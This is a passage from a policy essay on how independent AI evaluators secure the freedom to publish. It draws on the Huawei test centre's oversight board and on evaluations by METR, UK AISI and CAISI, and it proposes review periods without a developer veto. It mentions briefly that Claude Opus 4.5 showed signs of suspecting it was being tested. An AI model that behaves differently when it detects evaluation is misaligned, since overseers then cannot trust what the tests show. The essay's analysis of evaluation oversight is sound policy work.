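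A parliamentary committee complained in 2013 that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government responded by creating an oversight board, chaired by a senior GCHQ official, with members from ministries, phone companies and Huawei. Accountants checked every year that the laboratory worked independently of Huawei's headquarters. The board reported to the national security adviser, and the government published seven of its annual reports between 2015 and 2021.

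The reports became steadily more damaging. In 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance that it could manage the risks from Huawei's equipment. In 2019 it described serious and systematic defects in the company's software engineering. One product contained 70 full copies of the same encryption library, in four versions, some of them old and insecure. The laboratory also could not confirm that the source code it had inspected was the code running on British networks. An AI evaluator that tests a snapshot two weeks before launch has much the same difficulty confirming that the model it tested is the one released.

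Huawei accepted this arrangement because British phone companies were important customers and the government could exclude it from the market, as it later did for 5G networks. Few governments have that much leverage over an American AI developer. But the arrangement shows that evaluators can work inside a company, be paid by it, and still contribute to harsh public reports if somebody else signs them. For the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed, giving an outside board the final say on publication would settle more disputes than changing who employs them.

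### Does deeper access cost freedom to publish?

| Case | Access | Who could hold back the text | What appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5 | Unreleased model, its reasoning and confidential facts about its training | OpenAI | A reassuring report that disclosed OpenAI's right of approval |
| UK AISI on Claude Opus 4.5 | Unreleased snapshot with full chain of thought | The science ministry, and Anthropic if their private terms allowed it | A detailed study, including signs that the model suspected a test |
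| Huawei's test centre | Source code | The British government | Critical annual reports |
| CAISI on Kimi K3 | A model already on sale | The US government | One joint report during a general halt |
| Euro NCAP | Finished cars | Nobody outside the programme | Ratings for every car it tests |

METR's work on GPT-5 is the best evidence that deeper access comes with less control over publication. METR said OpenAI had the right to approve what it published because of the sensitive information involved. This reasoning has some merit, because an evaluator with deeper access could accidentally reveal more secrets.

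The other cases do not follow that pattern. UK AISI read Claude's full reasoning and published how often the model suspected it was being tested, a detail that a company might prefer to keep private. METR saw the raw reasoning of four companies' internal models in early 2026 and published a report on them under its own name. The Huawei centre had the deepest access and contributed to the harshest reports. CAISI stopped publishing even though it could test Chinese models without signing anything.

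When an evaluator has deep access, the developer has good reason to check a draft for secrets but not to approve its conclusions, and a contract can allow the first without the second. Universities that run drug trials commonly give the manufacturer 30 to 60 days to review a paper but no veto. An AI evaluator would need a shorter period, perhaps ten working days, because a finding about a model loses much of its value once a successor is out. The evaluator could also insist on marking every passage the developer removed, so that readers would know where something was missing.

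Such a clause binds only the developer, so it would have made no difference to CAISI in June 2026, when its own government ordered it to stop publishing.
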